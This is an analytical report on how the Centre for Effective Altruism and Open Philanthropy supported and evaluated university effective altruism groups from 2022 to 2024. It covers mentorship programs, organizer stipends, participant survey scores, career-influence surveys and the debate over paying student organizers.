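# How CEA and Open Philanthropy Evaluated Their Support for University Groups, 2022 to 2024

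## The programs and how CEA and Open Philanthropy divided the work

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. Its members work on problems such as global poverty, factory farming, pandemics and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them first learned about EA in a student group. A typical group runs an introductory fellowship (a discussion course of several weeks for newcomers) and offers talks and career advice.

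From 2022 to 2024, the main supporters of these groups were the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. CEA also runs the movement's online forum, the EA Global conferences and a community health team, all of which appear in its *CEA update, Q1 2021* (2021). Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker and the main channel for the giving of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy also funded CEA, so the two were not independent. For instance, it made two grants totaling $776,271 to CEA and the University of Oxford for a shared office.

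### Why students

CEA argued for supporting university groups largely because they reach people at a good time in their lives. In *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To?*, Pijpers, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023), who made up CEA's university team, wrote that students are still choosing careers, have time to explore new ideas and form lasting friendships while doing so. They added that student groups bring in so many newcomers each year that they may shape the culture of the whole movement.

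In December 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) estimated the value of an excellent full-time organizer in a recruiting post, *A huge opportunity for impact*. It assumed that the organizer would help about ten people a year into high-impact careers, and that each of them would create $2 million of extra value a year for 40 years. At a discount rate of 20%, the present value came to around $80 million for each year of the organizer's work. CEA acknowledged that the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program, was smaller because some of those people would have found EA anyway. It expected correcting for this to reduce the estimate several-fold. The $2 million figure, on which the rest of the calculation depends, relied on a rough estimate from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. CEA also cited an Open Philanthropy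 survey of 217 people with promising careers, who on average had first heard of EA or related ideas at college age.

Open Philanthropy's student grants came from its budget for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The team that made the grants existed to increase the number of people available for longtermist projects, such as reducing the risk of human extinction. The team's head, Claire Zabel, argued in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022) that these projects had plenty of money but too few suitable people. The team had committed about $60 million in 2021, and Zabel wanted it to save people's time even when that meant spending more money. Paying students directly suited this approach because each grant needed little staff attention.

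### What an organizer received

CEA built the University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP) for students who wanted to start a group from scratch. It piloted the program with seven groups in fall 2021, and 30 groups joined the following spring (Rothman and Gledhill, 2022, *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update*). According to its *University Group Accelerator Program* page, CEA offered a sample plan for the first semester (built around an introductory fellowship), a resource guide, training for organizers and discussion leaders, and money for group expenses such as food, posters or retreats. Main organizers could also get a stipend as pay for their time.

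Each organizer also had a mentor who had run a university group. According to the same team's *Retrospective* (2023), organizers and mentors in the fall 2022 round met weekly for one to three months, then every two weeks until the semester ended. CEA matched them based on experience, strengths and its best guess at whether they would get along. About 112 organizers from 63 groups took part, 104 of them with a stipend, and CEA brought 38 of the organizers together for a retreat.

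Before that round, CEA had tried using a two-week starter program as a filter. Groups from 81 universities took it, and 56 went on to UGAP. CEA then dropped the filter, partly because some organizers felt they were being interviewed when they had expected a mentoring call.

A beginner's playbook was less useful to organizers of established groups, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) admitted that it had no equivalent for them. In November 2022 CEA therefore limited UGAP to new and restarting groups and offered existing groups the Organizer Support Program (OSP), which provided between three weeks and a full semester of mentorship but no stipend. CEA merged UGAP into OSP in late 2023.

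For the fall 2023 rounds, CEA received 85 applications for UGAP, which had 43 participants, and 62 for OSP, which had 68. OSP probably had more participants than applications because CEA had asked one leader to apply on behalf of a whole group, so these figures do not give an acceptance rate. Pijpers and colleagues judged that most of the people CEA turned down could not yet talk comfortably about complicated EA ideas and needed to learn more first. The team had raised its bar as funding in the movement shrank. Outside the two mentorship programs, it also made 120 small expense grants to 91 groups between August 2022 and June 2023, totaling $329,809, or about $2,750 per grant.

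Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship gave organizers funding but did not provide a mentor. Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel explained it in July 2022 in *Announcing Open Phil's University Group Organizer and Century Fellowships*. (The Century Fellowship was a more selective two-year award for people early in their careers.) They would refer grantees to CEA and others for advice and fund groups at almost any university in the world. They also welcomed groups with no EA label, such as those on AI safety, forecasting or rationality. Zabel reasoned that someone convinced by the evidence on AI risk did not need to go through EA philosophy first.

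The pay was substantial for student societies. Open Philanthropy at first quoted full-time rates of $45,000 to $80,000 a year for undergraduates in the United States and $60,000 to $95,000 for others, scaled down for part-time work. The undergraduate range is roughly $22 to $38 an hour over a 2,080-hour year. Open Philanthropy later quoted part-time undergraduates $21 to $27 an hour. Most grantees worked 15 hours a week or less. Groups could also ask for expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year.

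Applicants described their experience, their group and the hours they planned to work, and could name references. Those who passed a first screen might then have to answer further questions in writing or on video, or sit an interview. Bergal gave four main criteria for an organizer:

- being truth-seeking and open-minded;
- having a strong understanding of the group's topic, or being aware of the gaps in it;
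- being socially skilled enough that people would not find them highly off-putting;
- genuinely caring about the group.

Bergal added the fourth later, after agreeing with a reader that the list could describe friendly, hardworking philosophers who behaved no more ethically than anyone else. Bergal listed ambition only among the secondary qualities, because an energetic organizer with a weak grasp of the ideas could misrepresent them to a lot of people. Bergal relaxed the first two standards in some cases, such as when a strong co-organizer vouched for the applicant or the university was far from any existing EA community. These are all judgments about a person made before the work begins, so they don't measure what a group goes on to achieve.

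By late July 2022, Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 (60%) of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly. A few weeks later, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), a smaller grantmaker in the movement, put Open Philanthropy's acceptance rate at about 68% and its own rate for university groups at just under 85%. So the fellowship was somewhat harder to get than the EAIF funding it was replacing, though most applicants succeeded.

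As of April 2024, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.87 million to fellows since 2022, in more than a hundred places, from Stanford and Oxford to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. That is less than a tenth of what Zabel's team had committed in 2021. The total covers every kind of group and does not separate EA groups from AI safety groups.

### Why CEA gave up the top universities

The fellowship took over work that CEA had been trying to do itself. CEA had long made Community Building Grants, which paid organizers in cities, countries and universities. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA's Community Building Grants are becoming more targeted* explains that in May 2021 CEA restricted the university grants to a short list of "focus universities" and asked the EAIF to consider everyone else. By that November the list included 17 universities, among them Harvard, Oxford, Cambridge,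 Stanford, MIT and Hong Kong University. CEA had chosen them mainly for the influence it expected an average graduate to have. Thirteen of the 17 groups had funding for at least a part-time organizer, up from 6 a year before.

In December 2021 CEA replaced the university grants with the Campus Specialist program. CEA would employ specialists for at least two years, at a starting salary of $66,900 to $80,000 in the United States for someone with no work experience. It wanted at least a dozen universities to have a staffed "Campus Centre" by 2024. CEA apologized for the old grants, whose one-year terms had left some organizers anxious about losing their income and career if they fell short of unclear standards.

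Four months later, CEA closed the program. In a post on 13 April 2022, it referred organizers seeking pay to Open Philanthropy's new fellowships. CEA kept UGAP, its small expense grants, and its work with city and national groups.

Part of the evidence came from two surveys in January 2022. In the first, CEA asked full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate, from 1 to 7, how useful they had found 13 types of CEA support and 8 types of support from others, such as the EAIF, the Global Challenges Project (which ran programs for student groups) and Lightcone (which had hosted a winter retreat). CEA's support averaged 4.2 and the others' 5.1. In the second, organizers of earlier-stage groups at focus universities, who had attended a CEA summit that month, gave averages of 4.8 and 5.4. CEA's average was therefore 82% of the others' in the first survey and 89% in the second,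 and CEA described its services as about 85% as valuable as the average service on offer.

These are small samples. CEA published point totals for the first survey, 246 for its own support and 201 for the rest. At an average of 4.2, 246 points is about 59 ratings, which could have come from five people. CEA had its own doubts about the comparison. It had divided its work into smaller items than anyone else's, which may have lowered each item's score. Some of those items, such as its British and American retreats, were meant for less involved organizers than the ones who answered. A low average also may not be a problem for a service that is very useful to a few people and easy for the rest to ignore. Still, CEA's support averaged lower in both surveys. Organizers in the first survey also found calls with CEA staff less useful than calls with outsiders, which was the closest the surveys came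 to comparing similar services. Neither average shows whether the support improved a group's results.

The scores probably mattered less than the state of the team. The head of CEA's groups team called the move a decision about focus, because in one year the team had tried to serve top universities, brand-new groups, and cities and countries, which all needed different things. Demand for basic support at focus universities had more than tripled, so the team was hiring just to keep up and had little time to visit campuses or experiment. Weekly remote management calls, a central feature of the Campus Specialist job, had been less useful than CEA hoped. Meanwhile, UGAP was going well. Its pilot scored 9.1 out of 10 on likelihood to recommend (LTR), which measures how likely participants say they are to recommend a program.

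CEA also worried that by serving every kind of group it could seem to "own" the field and discourage others from experimenting. It saw some evidence that this had happened at focus universities that year. It considered Open Philanthropy the better funder for organizers who might build something large and independent, and it stressed that the handover did not mean it had lost faith in work at top universities.

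Funding for university groups soon became more concentrated, contrary to any aim of having more organizations in the field. In August 2022, the EA Infrastructure Fund announced in *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* that it was directing most university applicants to Open Philanthropy and CEA. The fund was short of staff and thought Open Philanthropy could give student groups more strategic attention. It accepted that having fewer funders would make their mistakes more correlated, and that organizers would lose the monthly check-ins that came with its grants. Bergal and Zabel had already warned that they had less staff time set aside for student groups than CEA had had, and might be slow to make decisions and provide help.

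### Who was responsible for what, 2021 to 2025

- **May 2021:** CEA limits its grants for paid university organizers to focus universities. The EAIF considers the rest.
- **Fall 2021:** CEA pilots UGAP for new groups.
- **December 2021:** CEA launches the Campus Specialist program for focus universities.
- **April 2022:** CEA ends that program. Open Philanthropy takes over pay for organizers, while CEA keeps UGAP and small expense grants.
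- **August 2022:** The EAIF stops most university group funding.
- **November 2022:** CEA restricts UGAP to new and restarting groups and opens OSP to existing ones.
- **Late 2023:** CEA merges UGAP into OSP.
- **End of 2024:** Open Philanthropy passes the funding of EA groups to CEA and keeps AI safety groups.
- **July 2025:** Open Philanthropy closes its university program and hands most AI safety groups to Kairos, an AI safety organization that CEA had spun out in 2024.

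## What CEA's participant surveys found and what CEA changed

When CEA left support for groups at top universities to Open Philanthropy in 2022, it kept mentoring new groups, the student work that had earned its best scores. It published its fullest results for the fall 2022 round of UGAP, which 63 groups in 21 countries completed. Joris and colleagues asked the round's 112 organizers how likely they were to recommend that a new group apply. The 58 who answered gave an average of 9.04 out of 10, slightly below the 9.2 from 38 organizers in the previous round. Mentors averaged 8.7. Organizers valued the mentor meetings most, for emotional support as well as practical advice, and also rated the resource guide and stipends highly.

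Only about half of the organizers answered, and the question was essentially whether they liked the program. An organizer can enjoy the calls with a mentor and still run a group that doesn't change anyone's plans, so CEA also asked organizers about their members.

### Counting highly engaged members

CEA's main measure was the number of highly engaged EAs (HEAs), its label for people who have taken significant action on EA ideas. Organizers from 27 of the 63 groups reported a total of 104 to 119 HEAs among their members. They said 55 to 66 of these had become highly engaged that semester, an average of 2.0 to 2.4 new HEAs per group.

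CEA thought these numbers were too high. It believed organizers tended to overestimate how many HEAs they had, and perhaps also how many would not have become engaged without the group. Its own "very, very rough guess" was 15 to 25 counterfactual HEAs, or about a third of what the organizers reported. CEA did not explain how it chose the discount, or say whether the guess covered the 27 groups that answered or all 63.

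CEA was also skeptical of the metric itself. The definition did not specify which actions were significant, and organizers interpreted it very differently. One organizer might count only students who had changed their career plans, while another might include anyone who finished the introductory fellowship and kept attending. A count of HEAs did not measure a group's atmosphere, either. CEA used the metric because it had no better one at the time and wanted to make some comparisons.

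The other results were encouraging but hard to interpret. Fellowship participants did better than CEA's baselines on a quiz about EA ideas, although CEA thought the questions were fairly easy and the scores could have been higher. Of 54 organizers, 94.4% said they would host another fellowship. Almost 700 people completed an introductory fellowship at these groups in 2022, or about 11 per group, but that figure covers the whole year and the round only began in August. CEA had designed UGAP for beginners, but it estimated that perhaps a fifth of the organizers were more experienced than that.

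### What the guess implies about cost and effect

CEA divided its staff time into three parts. For about two months, three people spent 80% of their time on admissions and the start of the program, which comes to 4.8 person-months. Mentor calls took the equivalent of one full-time employee for four months, and the retreat took one employee two months. The total is 10.8 person-months, or 0.9 person-years. Dividing the 15 to 25 HEAs by 0.9 gives 17 to 28 HEAs per person-year, or one for every two to three weeks of one person's work.

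That low figure leaves out the stipends and the time of mentors outside the team. CEA named mentor time as a main cost but didn't estimate it, and gave no total for the 104 stipends. Each $1,000 in the average stipend would add $104,000 to the cost of the round, or about $4,200 to $6,900 per HEA.

A bigger problem is that UGAP did not necessarily produce these HEAs. CEA explained in a footnote that its guess compared the actual world with one in which the groups did not exist. To measure UGAP's effect, it would have had to compare the groups with what they would have been without the program, and many of them would have existed anyway.

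CEA had some evidence on this. It asked organizers what their semester would have looked like without UGAP, and 20 of them answered:

- 10 expected it to look the same or very similar;
- 11 would still have run a fellowship;
- 6 would not have run one;
- 3 would not have been organizers.

These were common themes in free-text answers, so the same person could appear under more than one theme. Almost everyone said they would have felt less supported or less confident.

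Suppose that the 20 organizers, who were fewer than a fifth of the round's total, were typical and that the HEAs were spread evenly across groups. UGAP's share of the 15 to 25 HEAs is then roughly 2 to 4 if it gets credit only for the 3 in 20 who would not otherwise have organized, and 8 to 13 if it gets credit for everyone who did not expect much the same semester without it. The true number could be outside that range. It would be higher if mentors helped groups that would have existed anyway to engage more of their members, and lower if a co-organizer would have stepped in for someone who stayed away.

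CEA still concluded that the benefits outweighed the costs. Its case rested partly on HEAs and partly on UGAP's value as a way to identify talented people and build a global network of organizers. It expected future rounds to take less work, about 0.6 of a person-year.

### Why the later scores are hard to compare

The next rounds came with more ratings, which seem to show steady improvement.

| Round | Program | Survey | LTR | Responses |
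|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2022 | UGAP | Retrospective | 9.04 | 58 |
| Spring 2023 | UGAP | Mid-semester | 9.00 | Not stated |
| Spring 2023 | UGAP | Retrospective | 8.94 | 19 |
| Spring 2023 | OSP | Mid-semester | 7.97 | Not stated |
| Spring 2023 | OSP | Retrospective | 7.29 | 34 |
| Fall 2023 | UGAP | Third week | 9.34 | Not stated |
| Fall 2023 | OSP | Third week | 8.84 | Not stated |
| 2024 | OSP (merged) | Not stated | 9.1 | Not stated |

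OSP's low score in spring 2023 is unsurprising, since the program was new and paid no stipend, and its participants already knew how to run a group. After that round, CEA gave more weight to time zones when matching mentors with organizers, and asked both after three meetings whether they wanted to switch. It also wrote a guide for OSP and improved its mentor training.

OSP's score then rose from 7.97 to 8.84, but CEA had surveyed the fall group in the third week and the spring group in the middle of the semester. The timing could matter a lot, because within the spring round OSP's score was 0.68 points lower in the retrospective than at mid-semester, and the apparent improvement between rounds was only 0.87 points. Mentor ratings in OSP also rose, from 8.74 to 9.44, but CEA had changed that question from how likely people were to recommend their mentor to how satisfied they were overall.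 CEA acknowledged that both the timing and the question had changed for the mentor ratings.

In 2024, 189 organizers from 34 countries took part in OSP, and CEA reported an average LTR of 9.1. OSP had absorbed UGAP by then, so the average included new groups, which had always given higher scores. That probably does not explain the whole increase, since the combined spring 2023 responses from both programs average only about 7.9. Organizers in 2024 probably liked the program more, unless CEA again surveyed them earlier in the semester.

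In May 2023, CEA held a summit for experienced organizers, who gave it an LTR of 7.68. CEA acknowledged that this was low for such an event, but its best guess was that the summit had led to coordination and relationships that would not otherwise have existed. CEA may have been right, but if a worthwhile event can get a low score, a high score is also weak evidence that an event was worth its cost.

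### Simplifying the programs

CEA learned most from its surveys when organizers described practical problems. The clearest case is the Starter Program, the short course that CEA had used as a filter for the fall 2022 round. Although the program received an LTR of 8.63, CEA called the results "decent but not great" and stopped running it as a separate program.

CEA had created the Starter Program partly because it feared having too few mentors for all the interested groups, but it ended up having enough. Organizers found the two-stage process confusing, and the more experienced ones found the opening session repetitive. CEA also thought it had encouraged a few groups whose organizers needed to learn more about EA first. It missed deadlines and sent some materials late while it was expanding quickly and training two new employees.

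The feedback included signs that the course had changed organizers' plans. CEA was enthusiastic about the strategy changes that 20 organizers described, unsure about those of 7 and slightly concerned about those of 1. But it judged these plans before the semester had begun, by how well they matched its own advice. The 25 groups that took the course but did not go on to UGAP might later have provided a comparison with the 56 that did, though a biased one, because some of the 25 were probably weaker to begin with.

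CEA merged UGAP into OSP, also for practical reasons. In summer 2023 it was considering the merger to simplify applications and reduce confusion, and by November it was describing OSP as UGAP's successor. In their review of 2023/24, Pijpers and colleagues said the merger was meant to reduce overhead. New organizers would still get a mentor.

With the merger, CEA stopped guaranteeing stipends to organizers of new groups. The surveys gave less support for this change, since organizers had named stipends among the most valuable parts of UGAP. In early 2023, CEA had wondered whether the organizers who valued the money were the ones it was most excited about, and wanted to interview more of them. It later considered paying only those in need, because organizers could also apply to Open Philanthropy. It eventually decided the money could probably do more good elsewhere, but it published no comparison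 of paid and unpaid organizers to support that.

Applications fell modestly after the change. UGAP and OSP together had 147 in fall 2023, and the merged program had 123 in spring 2024 and 128 that fall. AI safety groups were moving to their own program at the time, which may account for some of the decline. Satisfaction stayed high, but a survey of participants cannot include any students who never applied because they needed the money.

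### More evaluation, but no total cost

CEA knew that satisfaction scores and HEA counts were not enough to evaluate its programs. By September 2023 it was asking people whether they had taken specific actions, such as working at an EA organization, getting career advice from 80,000 Hours or taking the Giving What We Can pledge to donate 10% of their income. CEA said early data suggested that the pledges and advice calls of even a small portion of respondents would justify the programs' cost, but it warned of "many tricky counterfactuals" and did not publish the underlying figures.

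That winter, CEA also planned to check how well its ratings of applicants predicted what the organizers went on to do, and to adjust its bar for admission accordingly. This would have been useful evidence about selection, though not about whether mentoring helped. The 2023/24 review does not include the results. It says that CEA devoted about 0.3 of a full-time position to monitoring and evaluation that year and believed it now had a much stronger grasp of the scale of OSP's impact, but it gives no estimate of that impact.

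Readers also could not work out what the programs cost. The review included CEA's small expense grants, which came to $122,077 for 52 groups between August 2023 and June 2024. On 1 November 2024, a reader named Jason asked for the team's total spending, arguing that it would help small donors judge CEA's cost-effectiveness, help people with similar projects judge their chances of funding, and inform the debate about prioritizing elite universities. Joris Pijpers, who led the team, replied the same day that staff and expense grants were the largest items, followed by retreats, interns and payments to mentors. On 10 December, Pijpers wrote that the team still had the request in mind but had not prioritized it. The thread under the review contains no later reply and no total.

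### Returning to the top universities

CEA had already brought elite universities back into its plans. In July 2024 it began a pilot called Early OSP with 15 organizers at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. Mentoring was more intensive than in the regular program and started earlier, in the summer. CEA also held a planning retreat in August and scheduled a November workshop on how to keep students involved after their introductory fellowship.

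CEA wanted these groups to match or exceed the strongest earlier ones, such as Stanford's in 2020 and Cambridge's in 2021. By the 2026–27 academic year, it wanted each group to have at least 8 new highly engaged people a year taking significant actions motivated by EA principles. It also wanted each group to have at least 50 students complete an introductory fellowship and to send 15 to 20 members to EA conferences. CEA warned organizers against pursuing these numbers naively and expected to revise them.

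With the pilot, CEA returned to work it had given up in 2022, when organizers at top universities rated its help below other people's. According to CEA's announcement of the closure, the head of its groups team had concluded that CEA should serve one set of organizers very well before adding another. Pijpers argued in a comment on the pilot that CEA now met this condition, because the team's support for ordinary groups was firmly in place and reached hundreds of organizers. The team could also pass on whatever worked in the pilot to other groups. Pijpers accepted that most of the talented people CEA hoped to reach were not at these few universities, but thought it was right to spend some extra effort there. From May to October 2024, the pilot took about 20% of the team's time, and support for groups in general took at least 30%.

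In December 2024 CEA still had fewer than three full-time staff for university groups. That month it announced that it would not run its usual winter retreat for organizers or its summer internship, so that it could concentrate on OSP and the pilot. The previous winter retreat had an LTR of 8.9, and CEA thought both programs were relatively valuable, but it preferred work that more directly helped organizers run better groups.

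The pilot's first results were positive. In September 2024 its organizers gave it an LTR of 9.6. In February 2025 Pijpers reported in *Joris P's quick takes*, a series of short forum posts, that applications for introductory fellowships had risen from an average of 14 per group to 32. The figures for the earlier year were incomplete, and two of the groups had started from zero. Such groups would probably have recovered somewhat once anyone energetic took over, and CEA did not compare the pilot universities with similar ones outside the pilot.

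### What CEA reported for 2025

A year later CEA had figures for members as well as applicants. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports 84 highly engaged members at the pilot groups in 2025, up from 36 in 2024, and about 275 at the other university groups CEA supported, up from about 200. The report gives these as increases of 233% and 135%, apparently because it expresses the 2025 totals as percentages of the 2024 totals. The actual increases are 133% and about 38%.

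CEA's target was 8 new highly engaged members per group each year. The pilot groups had 84 highly engaged members in 2025, which would be 8.4 per group if the pilot still had ten groups, but that count includes any who were already engaged the year before. The comparison is closer for the groups' fellowships, which had 235 graduates in 2025, up from 113. That would be about 24 per group, against a target of 50. CEA had until 2027 to reach both targets.

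The gap between 133% and 38% also doesn't measure the effect of the extra support. The pilot groups are at unusual universities and started from a low base, and several, including Stanford's, needed to be revived. CEA increased the number of groups it supported during the year, and some of the growth may have come from that.

CEA was using HEAs as a headline measure three years after describing its doubts about them. It had also begun using LinkedIn to count people who held high-impact jobs and had taken part in a CEA program in the previous three years. It found about 2,700 in 2025, up from about 2,250. This count comes closer to measuring what CEA ultimately wants from student groups, but it covers all of CEA's programs, and Li and colleagues stressed that they were not claiming that CEA caused these career changes.

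For OSP, CEA mostly published participation figures and mentor ratings. Benzo and CEA Groups Team (2025), in *One of the Highest-Impact Things You Can Do As A Student?*, reported an average mentor satisfaction of 9.5 and invited city and national organizers to apply as well. CEA's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* page for the fall 2026 round gives 9.4 and confirms that organizers receive no stipend. In November 2025, when the program had 119 groups, the CEA employee running it described what organizers had said about a semester without OSP. Several said they would not have run their group at all. This time CEA gave selected quotations, in a post meant to attract applicants, and did not say how many people had answered or how many expected the semester to be much the same without OSP. The rough calculation that was possible for fall 2022 therefore can't be done for this round.

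In *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA's chief executive and chief of staff acknowledged that CEA still needed better evidence to assess its cost-effectiveness and identify its best projects (Zach and Oscar, 2026). They put its operating costs for 2025 at $21.8 million but gave no separate figure for university groups. In January 2026, CEA hired Rory Fenton to lead strategy and evaluation. A month later, in reply to a reader's question, Fenton wrote that measuring CEA's impact on careers and donations was a top priority, but that for now "I'm still in learning mode".

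## Open Philanthropy's career surveys and the dispute over paying organizers

While CEA mostly asked organizers about their students, Open Philanthropy asked people who already worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had led them toward that work. It ran one survey in 2020 and a similar one in 2023, partly to evaluate its own grants.

Eli Rose ran the first survey with Claire Zabel. As Rose explained in *Introduction & Takeaways*, they mostly invited people whom they or their advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. The 217 respondents told their life stories and assessed 34 organizations, writers and other influences connected to EA, which took many of them more than two hours.

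*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020: EA Groups* reports that when respondents listed the few things that had affected them most, they named EA groups more often, "by far", than anything else among the 34. University groups got 65 to 75% of the credit that respondents gave to groups of all kinds, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard together got 40 to 55%.

Asya Bergal published some results of the 2023 survey in a 2026 post urging more people to work on bringing talent into AI safety and related fields. The respondents included employees of AI labs, staff at AI safety organizations and promising people early in their careers. Open Philanthropy asked them to name the four most important influences on their career path without giving them a list, so they could write answers such as "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". Of 329 respondents, 82 (25%) named a university group, the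 most common answer, while 66 (20%) named 80,000 Hours and 38 (12%) named the EA Global and EAGx conferences. Bergal warned that the categories were somewhat subjective. They also differ in breadth, since "university group" covers every campus and 80,000 Hours is a single organization.

### Why 25% and 5% are not a trend

In August 2022, Zabel and Bergal had reported a much smaller figure in their post explaining the new fellowships. Survey respondents gave EA groups 6 to 7% of all the credit they gave to EA-related sources for being on their current path. Student groups received two thirds to three quarters of that, or about 4 to 5% of the total.

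Zabel's figure is a share of credit and the 2023 figure is a share of people, so the difference between them doesn't show that student groups had become five times as important by 2023. The same respondents could produce both figures. If 25 out of 100 respondents each gave a student group a fifth of their credit and the other 75 gave it none, student groups would have 5% of the credit, even though 25% of the respondents named one.

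Identifying a trend would require asking the same question in 2020 and 2023. The closest match to the 2023 question is the 2020 question about the few biggest influences, and groups already ranked first on it.

The share of credit also depends heavily on which other options the survey offers. Across the 34 items in the 2020 survey, groups and online discussion platforms together got 10 to 20%. When Rose used a question that also let respondents credit particular people they had talked to, those people got about 30%, and groups and platforms got about 10%. But respondents may have met some of those people through a group. Bergal's post describes Adam, who joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety group and made most of his close friends there. He met the researcher Buck Shlegeris at one of the group's retreats, then applied to MATS, a research training program, and later went to work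 at Redwood Research. Someone with that history could reasonably credit the group, the retreat, Shlegeris or MATS.

### The people Open Philanthropy did not survey

Adam had believed from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening if anyone built it, and he might have found the field without a group at Harvard. A survey of people who have already reached a career, or nearly reached one, can't show whether he would have, because it doesn't compare them with similar students who had no group to join. It also leaves out the members who went on to do something else. The 82 people who named a university group could have come from groups with a thousand members in total or a hundred thousand, and the cost of each success would be very different.

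The invitations affected the results too. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020: Respondent Info*, reported that 44% of respondents had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 15 universities. In the 2019 EA Survey, which was open to anyone in the movement, the figure was about 15%. The strong showing of Oxford and Harvard may therefore partly reflect whom Open Philanthropy and its advisers knew. Most of the effects respondents described in 2020 had happened between 2015 and 2018, before UGAP or the University Organizer Fellowship existed. The 2020 results suggest that some student groups, mostly at famous universities and often run with much less money than later groups, had mattered a great deal to some people. They are weak evidence about the effect of a new group with a CEA mentor or a paid organizer.

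Rose acknowledged most of this. The survey was mainly "data about success stories", and it would not have included anyone EA had wholly repelled. CEA was less careful when recruiting. In June 2025, Benzo and CEA Groups Team told prospective organizers that the same 217 responses indicated groups play "a very large role in changing career trajectories".

### The case for higher pay

According to the survey, some groups had helped many more promising people than others, even among top universities. Zabel took this as a sign that moderate differences between organizers could matter a lot. Leaving aside other risks, Zabel was "pretty confident" that paying organizers $35 an hour instead of $20 would be worth the money if it increased the chance of having a very strong group, rather than a median one, by 5 percentage points. The median group would have perhaps less than half as many strong members.

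As an illustration, if one organizer works 15 hours a week for 30 weeks, the extra $15 an hour costs $6,750 a year. Dividing by 0.05 gives $135,000 for each additional very strong group. If such a group has four more strong members than a median one, that is about $34,000 per additional strong member. CEA had assumed in 2021 that a person in a high-impact career could create $2 million of extra value a year, and anyone who believed a figure even close to that would be willing to pay $34,000.

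The result depends on the 5 points, though, which Zabel offered as a threshold rather than an estimate. If a group has three paid organizers and the raise adds only 1 point, each additional strong group costs about $2 million. Zabel didn't publish Open Philanthropy's own cost-effectiveness estimates, which were rough and partly sensitive. Zabel wasn't sure that higher pay would have the hoped-for effect, but called it "an experiment worth trying for a few years".

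The differences between universities are weak evidence for the 5 points. Groups differ in age, as Rose had noted, and also in their students and in how close they are to researchers who can help. Even if organizers explain most of the variation, more money may not attract better ones. An experiment would have offered different rates to similar organizers, but Open Philanthropy set pay by location, role and experience. Bergal also encouraged students to apply even if they would have done the same work as volunteers, arguing that people generally do better work when paid. If pay does not improve their work, a good part of the money had no effect.

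Zabel saw several risks in generous pay. It could attract people who did not share Open Philanthropy's goals, which is a problem when a group's results are hard to measure and the funder has little time for vetting. The money might also do more good elsewhere, and the spending might look frivolous. But Zabel had heard many anecdotes of promising people who were put off by low pay, some of whom then took paths that seemed less valuable. As for appearances, Zabel generally preferred to explain a good but unusual decision rather than give it up for fear of disapproval.

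In practice, Open Philanthropy paid undergraduates $21 to $27 an hour, closer to the lower of Zabel's two rates, and paid other part-time organizers in the United States $25 to $32. UGAP paid less. In a November 2023 funding guide, the Centre for Effective Altruism listed UGAP's stipend as $1,500 a semester for 5 to 7 hours a week, or about $14 to $20 an hour if a semester lasts 15 weeks.

### A complaint from Columbia

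The career surveys were likely to miss people like Dave Banerjee. He resigned in 2023 after a year as president of Columbia University's EA group and explained on the EA Forum why he was leaving the movement.

Banerjee had loved his introductory fellowship. Three months after he got involved, he attended an EA Global conference in San Francisco and then a retreat for people who build longtermist groups. Nearly everyone he talked to there told him that AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home agreeing with them. He later decided that he had been "duped". He argued that newcomers at a retreat spend days hearing confident claims about unfamiliar subjects, have no time to check them, and may not want to disagree with their hosts. He also noticed that people in EA rewarded him for caring about AI safety and asked him to justify himself only after he had stopped.

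Banerjee thought he had later done the same thing to others. At the end of a fellowship he was leading, he asked the participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. He encouraged those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the participants who had said climate change or global health. He thought that repeating this over several years would fill a group with people who had all reached the same conclusion without much reasoning of their own.

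He called his pay "outrageous". Other students ran their clubs for free, and he expected the campus newspaper to attack the group if it found out. The money had not made him take the role more seriously, and he believed most organizers came from wealthy families and didn't need it. He proposed paying only students with financial need, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour if Open Philanthropy's survey of organizers showed that pay helped somewhat. If it showed little or no effect, he wanted the stipends to end.

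Jessica McCurdy, who then led CEA's university groups team, replied that CEA shared many of these worries. CEA's interviewers put counterarguments to applicants to check that they understood the ideas they agreed with, though McCurdy acknowledged that this screening sometimes failed. McCurdy also apologized for Banerjee's experience at a CEA summit, but disagreed that retreats work mainly by weakening people's judgment. McCurdy argued that students rarely get several days to think about what they want to do with their lives, and that at a retreat they can meet people who have acted on these ideas. But McCurdy thought it important that students have other communities to go back to.

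The two held similar views on pay. McCurdy had worked several part-time jobs in college, and a stipend let McCurdy spend that time on the group instead. In the last semester, McCurdy no longer needed the money and opted out. CEA had since made its own stipends opt-in and held back part of the payment until organizers did the required work. McCurdy sympathized with paying organizers according to need but thought need was hard to assess.

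Banerjee was describing one group, plus what he had heard from organizers at other selective American universities, and he acknowledged that he probably overestimated how much discussion leaders influence people. His account can't show how common these problems were. Students who felt manipulated and left would probably never have been invited to take the career surveys, so the surveys can't show that the problems were rare. Banerjee's and McCurdy's experiences with pay suggest that a stipend has the most effect on students who would otherwise have to take another job.

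### The end of undergraduate stipends

Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, announced that after 31 December 2024 EA groups would have to apply to CEA instead of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy would keep funding other groups, most of which worked on AI safety, but would not offer new stipends to any undergraduate organizers. It would still pay for their groups' expenses and for non-students who organized full-time. The following January, Rose added that graduate students in non-EA groups could still get stipends, and called their omission an oversight.

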